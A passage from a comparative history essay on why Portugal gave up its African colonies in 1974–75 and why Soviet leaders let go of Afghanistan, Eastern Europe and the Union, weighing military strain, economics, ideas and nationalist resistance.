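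Portugal did not run out of money. Its economy grew quickly throughout the war, and the state held large gold reserves. Ferraz finds a positive relationship between special military spending overseas and economic growth. That doesn't show that the war made Portugal richer, because tourism, foreign investment and money sent home by emigrants were also increasing, but it makes a purely fiscal explanation of the retreat hard to defend.

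### Why the regime stayed

By the end of 1964, Britain and France had left almost all of their African colonies, while Portugal's third war had begun only a few months earlier. Salazar and Caetano had several reasons to keep Portugal's colonies longer.

The settlers were one reason Portugal found it hard to leave Africa. The government had encouraged emigration there since the 1940s, and the white populations of Angola and Mozambique kept growing during the wars. A withdrawal would have put half a million Portuguese at risk. But the settlers didn't make the decision to stay, and they had much less political power than the French settlers in Algeria. The New State allowed them no independent parties and distrusted those who wanted more autonomy from Lisbon.

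Ideology probably mattered more. In 1951 the regime renamed the colonies "overseas provinces" and began insisting that Portugal was a single nation spread over several continents. A government that had said this for years could not easily present independence as the successful end of a colonial mission, as Macmillan had. Portugal's own history also warned its rulers against losing territory. In 1890 Britain forced Portugal to give up its claim to the land between Angola and Mozambique. Olivas Osuna traces the spread of republican ideas in the army to this humiliation, and the army later helped to remove the king.

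The economic argument is that Portugal was too weak to keep the benefits of its colonies without ruling them. British and French companies could expect to keep selling and investing in Africa after independence. Portuguese firms relied on protected markets and on cotton that African farmers had to sell at low official prices, so they would have struggled against foreign competitors. Amílcar Cabral, who led the independence movement in Portuguese Guinea, argued that Portugal could not give up direct rule because it had no other way to profit from Africa.

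The economic case for keeping the colonies was good in 1961 but weaker by 1973, because Portugal had signed a trade agreement with the European Community in 1972. However, Angola, the most valuable colony, had begun exporting oil, and the price of oil quadrupled in the winter before the coup. Angola was becoming more valuable as Portugal lost it, so falling profits cannot explain why the army moved when it did.

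Portugal's allies did not force it to give up its empire either. France sold it helicopters. The United States apparently supported a 1961 plot against Salazar by his defence minister, Júlio Botelho Moniz, who wanted a political solution in Africa. After the plot failed, Washington complained more quietly because it needed its air base in the Azores.

### Young men who did not turn up

Mediapart reports that from 1968 military service lasted four years, two of them in Africa. Many young men avoided it by leaving the country. Cardina and Martins found in *Evading the War* that the share of men who missed their medical inspection rose from 11.6 percent in 1961 to more than 20 percent by 1970. In all, about 200,000 of the million men registered for service failed to appear.

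These absences were only partly a protest. Well over a million people left Portugal between 1960 and 1974, many illegally and most for better wages in France and elsewhere. A 1968 army study showed that absences were highest in the regions with the most emigration. Men had also missed inspections before the war, including 16.6 percent in 1933. Cardina and Martins think it is misleading to separate economic from political motives too strictly, since a man who left for a job in Paris might also have been glad to escape two years of service in Africa.

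Desertion was rarer but grew steadily. The army recorded 718 cases in 1968, 1,405 in 1973 and at least 8,639 over the whole war. More than half occurred in Portugal itself and its Atlantic islands, often while soldiers were on leave before shipping out. Most deserters in Angola and Mozambique were local recruits. Guinea, where the fighting was worst, had only 214 cases, but soldiers there had few places to run to, so the number is a poor measure of their morale.

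After the war, four generals wrote a book claiming that politicians had betrayed a victory in Africa. They counted just 181 desertions, all in the colonies, and took this as a sign that the public had accepted the war. The archival figures refute that claim. But the government never ran short of private soldiers, because it could replace missing men with African recruits and longer service. Emigration may even have helped the regime for a time by removing many young men who would otherwise have caused trouble at home.

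Conscription also brought opponents of the regime into the army. In 1967 the banned Communist Party told its members not to desert individually. The army normally sent recruits whom the police had listed as activists to a special disciplinary company. But in 1970 the army minister warned the police about the possible repercussions of sending 31 men with a university background, including 12 medical students, to that company at once. The police agreed to relabel such men as "suspicious" so that they could join ordinary units under surveillance. Many former students became junior officers and served alongside career soldiers for two years at a time.

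### The shortage of captains

The Portuguese fought mainly with companies of about 150 men, usually under a captain. Olivas Osuna notes that most field operations had no officer above that rank, while senior officers loyal to the government generally stayed in Lisbon doing administrative work. The army therefore needed many captains, and career officers could expect repeated two-year tours in Africa with only short breaks at home. By 1973 some were on their third or fourth tour.

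Fewer young men wanted to become army officers. By the early 1970s the Military Academy filled only a small part of its places, although it had abolished fees and begun paying its cadets in 1958. That reform had also changed who became an officer. Most of the men who later plotted against Caetano had graduated after 1958 and came from modest families, with little stake in the regime or in colonial business. In Africa they noticed that the white settlers they were protecting earned much more than they did.

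On 13 July 1973 the government tried to fill the gap in its permanent officer corps with Decree-Law 353/73, which let conscript officers join after a shortened course and count their earlier service towards seniority. A captain who had spent four years at the academy could now be junior to a former conscript. An amendment in August protected majors and more senior officers, which made captains and lieutenants angrier.

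Forty-five officers in Guinea signed a letter of protest to Caetano on 28 August. On 9 September officers met secretly at Alcáçovas, in southern Portugal (50 Anos 25 de Abril, *A primeira reunião do Movimento dos Capitães*, 2024). Delegates from almost every unit met in Lisbon on 6 October, split among four places because no room would hold them all. They agreed to resign together unless the government withdrew the decrees. According to 50 Anos 25 de Abril (2024), the army minister suspended the decrees six days later.

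The captains' movement grew after October, when it should have faded if they had cared only about promotion. At a meeting in Óbidos in December, some members called for a coup. Skórzyński (2025) also describes a revolt that began over the officers' treatment and became an attempt to end the wars. There was political discontent before the decree, too. In June 1973, supporters of the war held a congress of veterans in Porto, and more than 400 career officers with several tours behind them signed a statement refusing to recognize its authority. The decree's main effect was probably to bring together men who had already lost faith in the war and give them a fairly safe reason to meet.

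### The memory of Goa

The officers had a particular reason to fear defeat. In December 1961 India invaded Goa, Damao and Diu, Portugal's last small territories on the Indian coast, outnumbering the garrison more than ten to one. Salazar told the governor, General Manuel Vassalo e Silva, that he expected no surrender and there could be only victorious or dead soldiers. The general surrendered in less than two days, which saved some 3,000 lives. India held the prisoners for about five months. Salazar then expelled the general and several other officers from the army, and the regime's propaganda blamed them for the loss.

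Guinea looked as if it might end the same way. General António de Spínola, who governed it from 1968 to 1973, built schools, clinics and roads alongside his military operations, and came to believe that Portugal could not win by force. In May 1972 he met President Léopold Senghor of Senegal, who offered to help arrange talks with the guerrillas. Caetano refused. Spínola wrote in his memoirs that Caetano told him he would rather leave Guinea after an honourable military defeat than through an agreement with terrorists, which would set a precedent for the other colonies. Spínola had reason to tell the story this way, but it fits Caetano's public policy.

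This idea alarmed the men who would have to suffer the honourable defeat. Settlers in Mozambique were already blaming them. In January 1974, after guerrillas killed a farmer's wife, a crowd of whites in the port of Beira threw stones at the officers' mess and accused the army of failing to protect them. The news spread quickly among the captains.

### The book and the coup

On 22 February 1974 Spínola, by now the deputy head of the armed forces, published *Portugal and the Future*. He wrote that the wars had no military solution and proposed a federation in which the African territories would govern themselves but remain linked to Portugal. This was far less than the guerrillas wanted, and it would have seemed cautious in Paris in 1958. But he was the country's most famous general, and he was saying in print what the censors had kept out of the newspapers for thirteen years. Caetano later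 wrote that when he finished the book he understood a coup was inevitable.

Caetano could not move towards Spínola's position without losing his other supporters. President Américo Tomás and the hardliners around him had allowed Caetano to become prime minister on the understanding that he would defend the colonies, and another general had plotted against him from the right as recently as December 1973. Caetano sided with the hardliners. On 14 March a group of elderly generals and admirals, whom the captains nicknamed the rheumatic brigade, pledged their loyalty to him. Spínola and his superior, General Francisco da Costa Gomes, stayed away, and Caetano dismissed them both.

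The captains now called themselves the Armed Forces Movement. On 5 March about 200 of them approved a programme of democracy, development and decolonization. A regiment at Caldas da Rainha rebelled too early on 16 March, and the government made about 150 arrests. Major Otelo Saraiva de Carvalho then planned the coup. The secret police had information about it at least a week in advance, but Caetano underestimated the plotters and had hoped to use them as a counterweight to the right.

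Shortly after midnight on 25 April, a radio station played a song as the agreed signal, and rebel units moved on Lisbon. In the city, a brigadier loyal to the government ordered a tank crew to fire on Captain Salgueiro Maia, who was leading a column of rebel cavalry. The gunner refused. Caetano surrendered to Spínola that afternoon in a police barracks surrounded by Maia's men and a cheering crowd. The secret police shot the only people killed that day, five by Olivas Osuna's count.

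Olivas Osuna thinks the coup continued an old habit. The Portuguese army had interfered in politics since 1820, and it produced up to twenty plots and attempted coups between 1926 and 1974. This history explains why the captains considered a coup, which officers in Britain would not have done. It does less to explain their success. Salazar had survived every earlier attempt, but in 1974 hardly anyone in uniform would fight for the government.

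### Guinea or Angola?

The three wars were going differently by then. In Angola, which had nearly half the troops, the independence movements were fighting one another, and Portuguese offensives had pushed the guerrillas back in the east. Most of the colony was peaceful and its economy was booming. In Mozambique, a large offensive in 1970 had overrun the guerrillas' bases in the north, but their movement, Frelimo, had shifted its effort to the centre of the country and was approaching the main roads and the white farms. In December 1972, Portuguese troops there killed several hundred villagers at Wiriyamu. *The Times* of London published the story in July 1973, but censorship limited its effect in Portugal.

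Portugal was closest to defeat in Guinea. In March 1973 the guerrillas began using Soviet portable missiles against Portuguese aircraft, which had supplied isolated garrisons and evacuated the wounded. In May the Portuguese abandoned their fort at Guileje. In September the guerrillas declared independence, and dozens of governments recognized their state. Relative to troop numbers in 1973, combat deaths over the whole war were about twice as high in Guinea as in Angola.

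Guinea had the greatest effect on the army. The first written protest came from there, Carvalho and Maia had served there, and its commander wrote the book that split the generals. But Guinea had little economic value and almost no settlers. In the earlier rule for a ruler's decision, p and b were both close to zero, so Portugal stayed largely because of L, the effect that leaving would have on Angola and Mozambique, where the army was doing better. Leaving Guinea would have freed 32,000 men and given the captains less reason to overthrow Caetano. The army might then have tolerated the war in Angola for several more years.

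### Had Portugal found an affordable way to fight?

John Cann, a former American naval aviator, argues in *Counterinsurgency in Africa* (1997) that Portugal found a way of fighting that suited a poor country. The army used light infantry on foot instead of expensive firepower, recruited many of its soldiers locally, kept the pace of fighting slow, and spent money on villages as well as military operations. A review in Small Wars Journal, *Book Review* (2013), recommended the book to American officers fighting insurgents.

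The financial evidence supports Cann. Portugal paid for three wars over thirteen years while its economy grew. *Wars of Colonial Portuguese Africa* reports that only about 400 soldiers died in action in 1973 and concludes that such low losses made the situation bearable. If poverty forced Portugal out of Africa, it is unclear why it hadn't done so by 1968.

But a low tempo also meant a long war, and the method relied on a small group of officers who had to serve repeated tours. The state could raise taxes, borrow and recruit Africans, but it could not quickly produce experienced captains, and its attempt to do so set off the revolt. The method was also vulnerable to cheap anti-aircraft weapons, because a garrison on foot in the forest could hold out only while helicopters could reach it. The method Cann describes worked best in Angola, but even there it did not give Lisbon a way to end the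 war.

The Portuguese case partly supports both sides of the argument between Mack and Merom. Merom can point out that the dictatorship had military weaknesses, since it was short of officers and, in Guinea, lacked control of the air, though it was short of officers largely because young men did not want the career. Mack expected a long war to divide the elite of a closed regime, and it did. But the faction he stressed, the technocrats who wanted to join Europe, did not bring the regime down. The break came from men in their thirties whom the regime had not counted as part of the elite, even though it depended on them more than on any minister. A government with automated forces might not depend on such men.

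Portugal had no free elections or free press, so discontent took longer to reach the government. Caetano couldn't lose a vote over Africa, and newspapers couldn't report how many of his officers had given up on the wars there. An elected government would probably have had to choose between negotiating and resigning some years earlier. The delay led to thousands of deaths, most of them African, and left the regime with no successor to hand the problem to.

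### Eighteen months

The coup left the future of the colonies unsettled. Spínola, who became president, insisted that the officers remove a promise of self-determination from their programme before publishing it. He wanted a ceasefire, a gradual transition and referendums on a federation.

The soldiers made Spínola's plan for a federation impossible. Many units in Africa stopped patrolling and agreed local truces with the guerrillas, and demonstrators in Lisbon demanded that no more troops go out. Few conscripts were willing to risk dying for a federation when the government had already admitted that the war had no military solution. The guerrillas knew this and had no reason to accept less than independence. At the end of July Spínola signed a law recognizing the colonies' right to independence, and he resigned as president two months later.

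Portugal recognized Guinea-Bissau in September 1974. Mozambique became independent in June 1975, and Cape Verde and São Tomé followed in July. At least half a million settlers and others fled to Portugal, most of them from Angola, where the three independence movements had begun a civil war. On 10 November 1975 the last Portuguese high commissioner in Luanda announced that he was transferring power to the Angolan people, without naming a government to receive it, and sailed home with the remaining troops.

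## Why did the Soviet leadership let go of Afghanistan, Eastern Europe and the Union?

Between 1986 and 1991 the leaders in Moscow gave up the war in Afghanistan, then control of Eastern Europe, and finally the Soviet Union itself. The retreats overlapped, but their causes differed. Only the war killed Soviet soldiers in large numbers. Hardly anyone in the Soviet Union was campaigning to leave Eastern Europe. The Union ended partly because the leaders of Russia, its largest republic, decided that Russia would do better without it.

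### Afghanistan: the decision to leave

Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979 to prop up a communist government that was losing control of the countryside, and about 100,000 of them were there for most of the 1980s. The official count of Soviet military deaths is about 15,000. Reuveny and Prakash (1999), in *The Afghanistan war and the breakdown of the Soviet Union*, list estimates of up to 100,000, though several of their sources are close to the official figure. If the official figure is right, France lost about ten times as many soldiers in Algeria, relative to population. Perhaps a million Afghans died.

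The war was also fairly cheap. In June 1989 the prime minister, Nikolai Ryzhkov, put its cost at about 5 billion roubles a year, when the published defence budget was 77 billion. The Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media, however, describes the expense as a constant drain on a weak economy. Reuveny and Prakash think the war did the Soviet Union enormous harm, but even they did not find enough evidence that its economic effect was critical.

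Mikhail Gorbachev became leader of the ruling Communist Party in March 1985 and at first tried to win the war in Afghanistan. He put one of the army's most distinguished generals in charge and approved heavier fighting. But that October the Politburo, the small committee that ran the party, also adopted withdrawal as its aim. In July 1986 Gorbachev announced that six regiments would leave by the end of the year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Plan Cutbacks in Afghanistan* (1986). Three were anti-aircraft regiments, though the rebels had no aircraft.

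On 13 November 1986, the Politburo agreed to withdraw half of the Soviet troops from Afghanistan in 1987 and the other half in 1988. According to the Wilson Center's *CPSU CC Politburo Meeting Minutes (excerpt)* (1986), Gorbachev warned that without a change of approach the war would go on for another 20 or 30 years. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the general staff, told the meeting that Soviet soldiers had at some point occupied every piece of land in the country, yet the rebels held most of it. He said the army could keep the situation as it was, but "we have lost the battle for the Afghan people".

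Gorbachev's foreign policy aide took blunter notes of the same meeting. In Chernyaev (1986), *Politburo on Afghanistan*, Gorbachev says they have to "get out of this mess" and that socialism there is not their goal. In both records, the members mostly discuss how to leave a friendly or neutral government behind, and nobody mentions how many Soviet soldiers had died or what the war had cost.

They talked about costs at other meetings, and were more willing to spend money than to lose lives. In the University of Maryland's *Notes from Politburo Meeting, 26 February 1987 (Excerpt)* (1987), Gorbachev calls the expense of aid enormous but justified if it solves the Afghan problem. In notes of another meeting, also from the University of Maryland, Ryzhkov says that it is "better to pay with money and kerosene, not with men", and that people at home don't understand why the army has been in Afghanistan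 for seven years.

The Politburo adopted withdrawal from Afghanistan as its aim nearly a year before the rebels first fired American Stinger anti-aircraft missiles in September 1986. Americans nonetheless often credit the missiles with driving the Soviet army out, and Reuveny and Prakash likewise treat 1986 as the turning point, because the rebels were by then well armed and winning many battles. The missiles probably did make it harder for anyone to propose another offensive.

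The decision to leave Afghanistan bears on the disagreement between Mack and Merom about closed regimes. Merom expects a dictatorship to lose a small war mainly for lack of military strength, but Akhromeyev said the army could hold on. Mack expects a long war to divide the elite, yet by November 1986 no one in the Politburo was arguing for staying. Under the earlier rule for a ruler's decision, the leaders' own estimate of p had fallen close to zero, so moderate costs were enough to make them leave. L, the damage that leaving might do elsewhere, helps explain why the withdrawal took more than two years.

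In April 1988 Afghanistan and Pakistan signed the Geneva accords, with the United States and the Soviet Union as guarantors. The rebels were not a party to them. The accords set a timetable for the Soviet withdrawal, which began on 15 May and ended on 15 February 1989. Moscow kept sending the Afghan government weapons, fuel and food, and Washington kept arming the rebels. The Afghan president, Mohammad Najibullah, outlasted the Soviet Union but lost power in April 1992, a few months after Moscow stopped its aid.

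### Veterans, mothers and the press

In the first years of the war in Afghanistan, the Soviet press reported that the army was only helping from the rear. The dead came home in unmarked coffins. From 1983 the army's newspaper described ambushes and casualties, and in February 1985, before Gorbachev took power, the party newspaper *Pravda* justified the war as defence of the southern border. Reports became franker after Gorbachev introduced *glasnost*, or openness. In 1987 the magazine *Ogonek* ran a series on the gloom and weariness of the troops, and *Pravda* printed letters complaining that the children of party officials were avoiding the draft.

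Reuveny and Prakash emphasize the veterans, about a million of them by their count, though other estimates are lower. Many came home to a state that would hardly admit they had been fighting, and they struggled to find jobs, housing and medical care. Some founded their own organizations, which was unusual in a country where the party controlled almost every association. Some also lobbied for monuments and on behalf of prisoners of war, and joined the militias of independence movements.

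By 1985 soldiers' families were writing to the party and the newspapers, but mothers organized on a large scale only in 1989, after the troops had left Afghanistan. The Committee of Soldiers' Mothers first campaigned for students who had been conscripted, and helped bring nearly 180,000 of them home early. It then campaigned against the brutal bullying of recruits.

So the press and the mothers' movement mostly became powerful too late to explain why Moscow left Afghanistan. Voters had no say either, since the first national elections with a real choice of candidates were not held until March 1989. The leaders probably worried about discontent, as Ryzhkov's remark suggests, but they could have kept a small war going for years without any risk of losing office.

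### Poland, 1980–81

Moscow was already becoming less willing to use force in Eastern Europe before Gorbachev. Soviet troops had crushed the Hungarian rising in 1956 and the Czechoslovak reforms in 1968, after which Leonid Brezhnev claimed a right to intervene wherever communist rule was in danger. In 1980 Polish strikers founded Solidarity, an independent trade union that soon had nearly ten million members.

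The Soviet army prepared to invade Poland, but the Politburo's commission on Poland unanimously ruled out using Soviet troops. *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (Brooks and Wohlforth, 2000) quotes a former KGB officer who recalled Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, saying that the quota of foreign interventions was used up. Wohlforth thinks the leadership was reluctant because of the burdens an invasion would bring. Poland had about 36 million people and an army that might have fought back, the Soviet Union was already fighting in Afghanistan, and Western governments would have imposed heavy sanctions.

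However, the Politburo kept Poland without invading. It had lost the will to send Soviet soldiers but was still willing to have Polish soldiers suppress Solidarity. It pressed the Polish government to act, and on 13 December 1981 General Wojciech Jaruzelski declared martial law and arrested thousands of Solidarity's members.

### Did Moscow pay its allies?

The economists Michael Marrese and Jan Vanous argued in 1983 that the Soviet Union was subsidizing Eastern Europe. It sold its allies oil, gas and raw materials for less than it could have earned in the West, and in return accepted machinery and consumer goods at prices no Western buyer would have paid. European empires had also claimed to be spending money on their colonies, but critics replied that they were taking money out.

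Suppose Moscow sent Hungary oil worth $100 on the world market and charged $70 for it. Hungary paid with buses priced at $70 that would have fetched only $40 in the West. The accounts would show no aid, but Moscow would have traded $100 of goods for $40 of goods, a hidden subsidy of $60. Marrese and Vanous added up such differences and estimated subsidies of $5.3 billion to $6.3 billion a year for 1974–78. *Soviet Subsidies to Eastern Economies* makes the same kind of comparison using Polish trade statistics for 1980. It concludes that Moscow was most likely paying for military, political and ideological benefits.

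Other economists challenged both the numbers and the motive. The result depends heavily on how much one marks down the buses, and the prices that East European goods fetched in the West also reflected tariffs and poor marketing. Brada (1985) asked in the subtitle of *Soviet subsidization of Eastern Europe* whether economics took precedence over politics. Franklyn Holzman compared the Soviet bloc to a customs union, whose members trade at their own prices behind a common barrier. When Britain joined the European Community, British shoppers began paying more than the world price for French butter, though this was not an attempt to buy France's loyalty.

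The critics proposed checking whether the East European countries also charged each other high prices for machinery and low prices for raw materials. If they did, the closed market was probably the cause. If only the Soviet Union traded on such terms, Marrese and Vanous were probably right that it was paying for something.

The figures for individual countries don't settle whether the Soviet Union was rewarding loyalty. Obedient Bulgaria received about $58 a head each year and Romania, the least cooperative ally, received nothing, but Romania also had its own oil and bought little from the Soviet Union.

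Whatever the motive, Moscow could have earned more by selling the oil elsewhere, and its officials knew it. The CIA concluded that Moscow had raised its oil prices in the 1970s and received a growing quantity of goods from its allies, but had not taken full advantage of its position. Randall Stone's *Satellites and Commissars* (1996), based on archives in Moscow, Warsaw and Prague, finds that the Soviet Union repeatedly tried to cut the subsidy and that its allies kept evading the cuts. At a summit in 1984, the Soviet leader, Konstantin Chernenko, publicly told the allies to deliver better goods.

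The subsidy alone does not explain 1989 well. The bloc based its oil price on the average world price over the previous five years, so soon after world prices crashed in 1986, the allies were paying about as much as other buyers, or more. Defence was a larger expense, which Brooks and Wohlforth put at 15 to 20 percent of the Soviet economy, at least four times the American share. To cut it substantially, the government needed better relations with the West.

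### 1989

In December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that every nation had the right to choose its own system and that he would cut the armed forces by half a million men. In June 1989 Solidarity won nearly every seat it could contest in a partly free Polish election, and by September Poland had a non-communist prime minister. Hungary opened its border with Austria to East Germans who wanted to leave. On 9 October some 70,000 people marched through Leipzig. The East German police did not attack, and the Soviet army, with more than 300,000 troops in the country, stayed in its barracks. A month later the Berlin Wall opened.

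Gorbachev did not intend to lose Eastern Europe, and he seems to have expected reformed communist parties to stay in power there. Brooks and Wohlforth think he hoped to end the Cold War by dissolving both military alliances, which would have left the Soviet Union a superpower, and that he accepted Western terms only between 1989 and 1991. He had decided in advance not to use force, without knowing how much he would lose as a result. Once people in Warsaw and Leipzig realized he would not use force, their governments could not last long. Romania's ruler ordered his forces to shoot, and more than a thousand people died there before and after his fall in December 1989.

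Perhaps a few hundred people had opinions that counted in Soviet policy on Eastern Europe. No Soviet conscripts were dying there, and no protest movement in Moscow was demanding that they come home.

### The Union

The Soviet Union was a federation of fifteen republics, each named after its main nationality. Gorbachev warned that ethnic tension could endanger "the destiny and integrity of our state" (quoted in Katz, *The Decline Of Soviet Power*). Soviet troops killed about twenty demonstrators in the Georgian capital, Tbilisi, in April 1989 and more than a hundred people in Baku, Azerbaijan, in January 1990.

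Lithuania declared independence in March 1990. On 13 January 1991 Soviet troops stormed the television tower in its capital, Vilnius, and killed fourteen people. Tens of thousands then gathered around the parliament, and the army did not attack it. Gorbachev denied ordering the assault on the tower. Boris Yeltsin, the head of the Russian republic's parliament, flew to Estonia, recognized the three Baltic republics as sovereign and appealed to Russian soldiers not to fire on civilians. A week after the killings more than 100,000 people protested in Moscow.

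While France had fought to keep Algeria, which most of its politicians still called French, Russia's leading politician sided with the republics that wanted to leave the Union. Many Russians had come to see the Union as a burden. Russia sold its oil and gas to the other republics cheaply, and in 1991 transfers from Moscow made up more than two-fifths of the budgets of Uzbekistan and Tajikistan. In 1989 the novelist Valentin Rasputin suggested that Russia itself might leave. In 1990 the exiled writer Alexander Solzhenitsyn told Russians that they had no strength for an empire and should let eleven of the republics go. People in most other republics were equally sure that they were the ones paying, and artificial prices made it hard to prove anybody wrong.

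In a referendum in March 1991, though, 76 percent of those who took part voted to keep the Union in a reformed version, as did 71 percent in Russia. Six republics refused to hold the vote. In June Russians elected Yeltsin as their president.

On 18 August, two days before Gorbachev was to sign a treaty giving the republics much more power, senior officials had him detained at his holiday house in Crimea. They included the defence minister, Marshal Dmitry Yazov, and the KGB head, Vladimir Kryuchkov. The next morning they announced that they had taken power, and they sent tanks into Moscow. Yeltsin resisted from the Russian parliament building, with a crowd of tens of thousands around it. The plotters planned an assault for the night of 20 August. The KGB's Alpha unit, which had stormed the tower in Vilnius, refused to lead it. Some tank crews had already gone over to Yeltsin. General Boris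 Gromov, the last commander in Afghanistan and now a deputy interior minister, kept his ministry's troops out of the attack. Three young men died in the streets that night, and Yazov ordered the army out of the city in the morning.

These officers had good reason to distrust their orders. Politicians in Moscow had blamed the army for Tbilisi and then for Vilnius, and generals complained that the politicians were also blaming it for Afghanistan. Reuveny and Prakash quote General Makhmut Gareyev as saying that political leaders must take responsibility for their actions instead of passing it to others. An officer who stormed the parliament in August 1991 could expect to be blamed too if the coup failed, and perhaps even if it succeeded.

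After the coup most of the republics declared independence. On 1 December about 90 percent of Ukrainian voters approved their country's declaration. A week later Yeltsin and the leaders of Ukraine and Belarus met in Belarus and declared that the Soviet Union no longer existed. The Russian parliament ratified the agreement by 188 votes to 6, and Gorbachev resigned on 25 December.

### Did Afghanistan break up the Union?

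Reuveny and Prakash argue that the war in Afghanistan was a key cause of the Soviet collapse. They say it convinced Soviet leaders that they could not hold the country together by force, discredited the army, gave non-Russians a common grievance, and pushed the press and the veterans into politics. They cite Eduard Shevardnadze, the former foreign minister, who said in 1992 that leaving Afghanistan had been the first and hardest step and that everything else had followed from it. They also report anti-war protests in Tajikistan in 1982 and Armenia in 1985, and widespread draft evasion in the republics.

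Some of this evidence is weak. Young men were avoiding the draft well before the war. A study that Brooks and Wohlforth cite found that the share of draft-age men trying to get out of service rose from 27 percent in 1964–73 to 38 percent in 1974–78. Reuveny and Prakash also note that the Lithuanian movement Sajudis declared independence its goal soon after the last troops left Afghanistan. But the declaration came on 16 February 1989, the anniversary of Lithuania's independence in 1918, which is a simpler explanation for the date. The leaders also kept using troops against civilians after Afghanistan, in Tbilisi, Baku and Vilnius, and gave up each time when the killing made matters worse.

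The war most clearly affected the army, by giving officers an early experience of taking the blame for a political decision. But they did not all respond in the same way. General Valentin Varennikov, who had directed operations in Afghanistan, supported the coup that Gromov helped to stop.

The political scientist Mark Beissinger gives the republics a much larger part. For *Nationalist Mobilization and the Collapse of the Soviet State* (2002) he compiled records of thousands of demonstrations and violent incidents. He describes a tide in which each movement's success made the next more likely. When Estonians defied Moscow and got away with it, Lithuanians and Georgians learned that they could too. Eventually even nations with weak movements were demanding sovereignty. Troops might have contained one rebellious republic, but there were now too many. The breakup of the Union, which had seemed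 absurd in 1987, looked unavoidable by 1991.

Beissinger's account explains the speed of the collapse. British officials made a similar mistake in 1957, when they forecast each colony's progress without considering what its neighbours would demand. But the tide of nationalism he describes depended on a government that was unwilling to kill large numbers of people at the start, and the explanation for that unwillingness lies in Moscow.

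### Economic decline or new ideas?

Scholars have argued for decades about why Moscow was unwilling to hold on. Brooks and Wohlforth say that economic decline left it little choice. Soviet growth had been slowing since 1960, and it slowed markedly more from the mid-1970s. By the CIA's estimate, which many economists think too generous, the Soviet economy was never larger than 57 percent of the American one. In 1987 the Soviet Union made 51,000 personal computers, while the United States made nearly 8.7 million. Soviet generals knew that the next generation of weapons would depend on electronics.

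Their best evidence comes from men who hated the outcome. Akhromeyev, who killed himself when the coup failed, had written with a colleague that by the mid-1980s the Soviet Union no longer had the economic means to confront the United States. Yazov, who joined the coup, later agreed that the Soviet Union had to get out of the Cold War because it lacked the power to oppose so many rich countries. Both men wanted to blame Gorbachev for the collapse, so they had no motive to exaggerate the difficulties he faced. If people who rejected his ideas saw the same constraints, the ideas may not have mattered much.

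Robert English's *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End* criticizes Brooks and Wohlforth for favouring material causes to the exclusion of others, above all the influence of reformers known as the new thinkers. His book on these reformers traces them to the 1950s and 1960s, when officials and academics began travelling, reading Western work and coming to see the Soviet Union as part of a wider European civilization. *Rethinking New Thinking* (2001), a review in the Jesuit magazine America, accepts his argument that this rethinking continued after the political thaw ended in the mid-1960s. If he is right, the ideas that shaped policy after 1985 were much older than the crisis. Brooks and Wohlforth replied in *From Old Thinking to New Thinking in Qualitative Research*, and part of the dispute is whether the hard-liners had a real alternative to retreat.

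The figures that Brooks and Wohlforth give for Gorbachev's years help both sides:

| Year | Growth | Budget deficit (share of GDP) | Retreats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 4.1% | 2.4% | Time limit set for leaving Afghanistan |
| 1987 | 1.3% | 6.2% | |
| 1988 | 2.1% | 8.8% | Geneva accords; troop cuts announced |
| 1989 | 1.5% | 11% | Last troops leave Afghanistan; communist governments fall in Eastern Europe |
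| 1990 | −12% | 14% | Lithuania declares independence |
| 1991 | −13% | 20% | The Union dissolves |

The growth figures for the last two years are rough, but it is clear that the economy was stagnating when Moscow let Eastern Europe go and shrank badly only afterwards. Gorbachev moved towards large concessions in 1988, when the deficit was rising quickly, as Brooks and Wohlforth would expect. But much of that deficit came from his own reforms. A more cautious leader could have ruled a poor but stable country for some time longer, and Reuveny and Prakash agree that the economy was not about to break down.

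Brooks and Wohlforth also limit their claim to the overall change in foreign policy and do not try to explain the end of the Union. Decline explains well why the Soviet leaders wanted to spend less on weapons and clients, but it explains less well why they did not encourage their allies to shoot. Martial law in Poland had cost Moscow little in 1981, and the East German police could have tried something similar in 1989. On the day of the Polish election in June, the army of China, a much poorer country, was killing demonstrators in Beijing on its leaders' orders. Gorbachev would have lost Western loans and arms agreements if the police had shot demonstrators in Leipzig, so he also had practical reasons for restraint. But Brezhnev's generation had accepted such losses, so Gorbachev's refusal probably owed a good deal to his beliefs.

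Suri argues in *Explaining the End of the Cold War* that change on this scale needs both personal will and favourable circumstances.

### Was it decolonization?

The case for calling the Soviet Union an empire is strongest in the Baltic republics, which Stalin annexed in 1940, and in Central Asia, which the tsars conquered in the same decades that Britain and France were taking Africa. Moscow had Central Asians grow cotton for Russian mills, just as Portugal had Mozambicans grow it for Lisbon and Porto. Russians had also settled in the other republics, where about 25 million of them were living when the Union ended.

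Jansen and Osterhammel's objections are serious, and there are others. All Soviet citizens had the same formal rights, which few Africans under Portuguese or French rule ever did. Money flowed from the centre to the poorest republics, which is rare in colonies. Russia was also an odd metropole, because it had no Communist Party organization of its own for most of Soviet history and Russians suffered under the same dictatorship as everyone else. Beissinger also points out that explaining the collapse by calling the Union an empire is circular, since people mostly began calling it one because it collapsed.

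The word fits Lithuania better than Kazakhstan. More than 90 percent of those who voted in the Central Asian republics in March 1991 wanted to keep the Union, and their leaders had no part in the meeting that ended it. Kazakhstan declared independence on 16 December 1991, four days after the Russian parliament voted to leave.

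## How much of the retreat does loss of will explain?

Britain, France, Portugal and the Soviet Union all gave up territory that their armies could still have held for some time, which fits the claim that they lost the will to rule. But historians also credit nationalist resistance, pressure from other powers, and a worldwide loss of belief that colonial rule was legitimate. If any one of these would have ended the empires regardless of opinion at home, loss of will explains little of the retreat.

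### Resistance in the colonies

Historians who emphasize resistance say that the colonized freed themselves by making empire too expensive. In their view, weariness at home was a result of the resistance, not a separate cause. *Imperialism, Colonialism, and Decolonization*, an encyclopedia article, also says that the pressure for independence always came from the colony, but adds that the ruling country's response was crucial to the outcome.

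Chechnya is a useful test because Russia fought the same movement there twice. It pulled out in 1996 after a badly run and unpopular war of less than two years. In 1999 it went back with much more public support and kept the territory. The comparison is imperfect because the Chechens were more divided the second time, but they still resisted, and the larger change was in what Russians would tolerate.

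Stronger resistance also did not reliably bring faster retreat. In Africa, 33 colonies became independent between 1957 and 1966. According to the encyclopedia article, the rulers of much of the continent virtually abandoned their colonies at the first sign of popular opposition. Algerians, however, had to fight for more than seven years.

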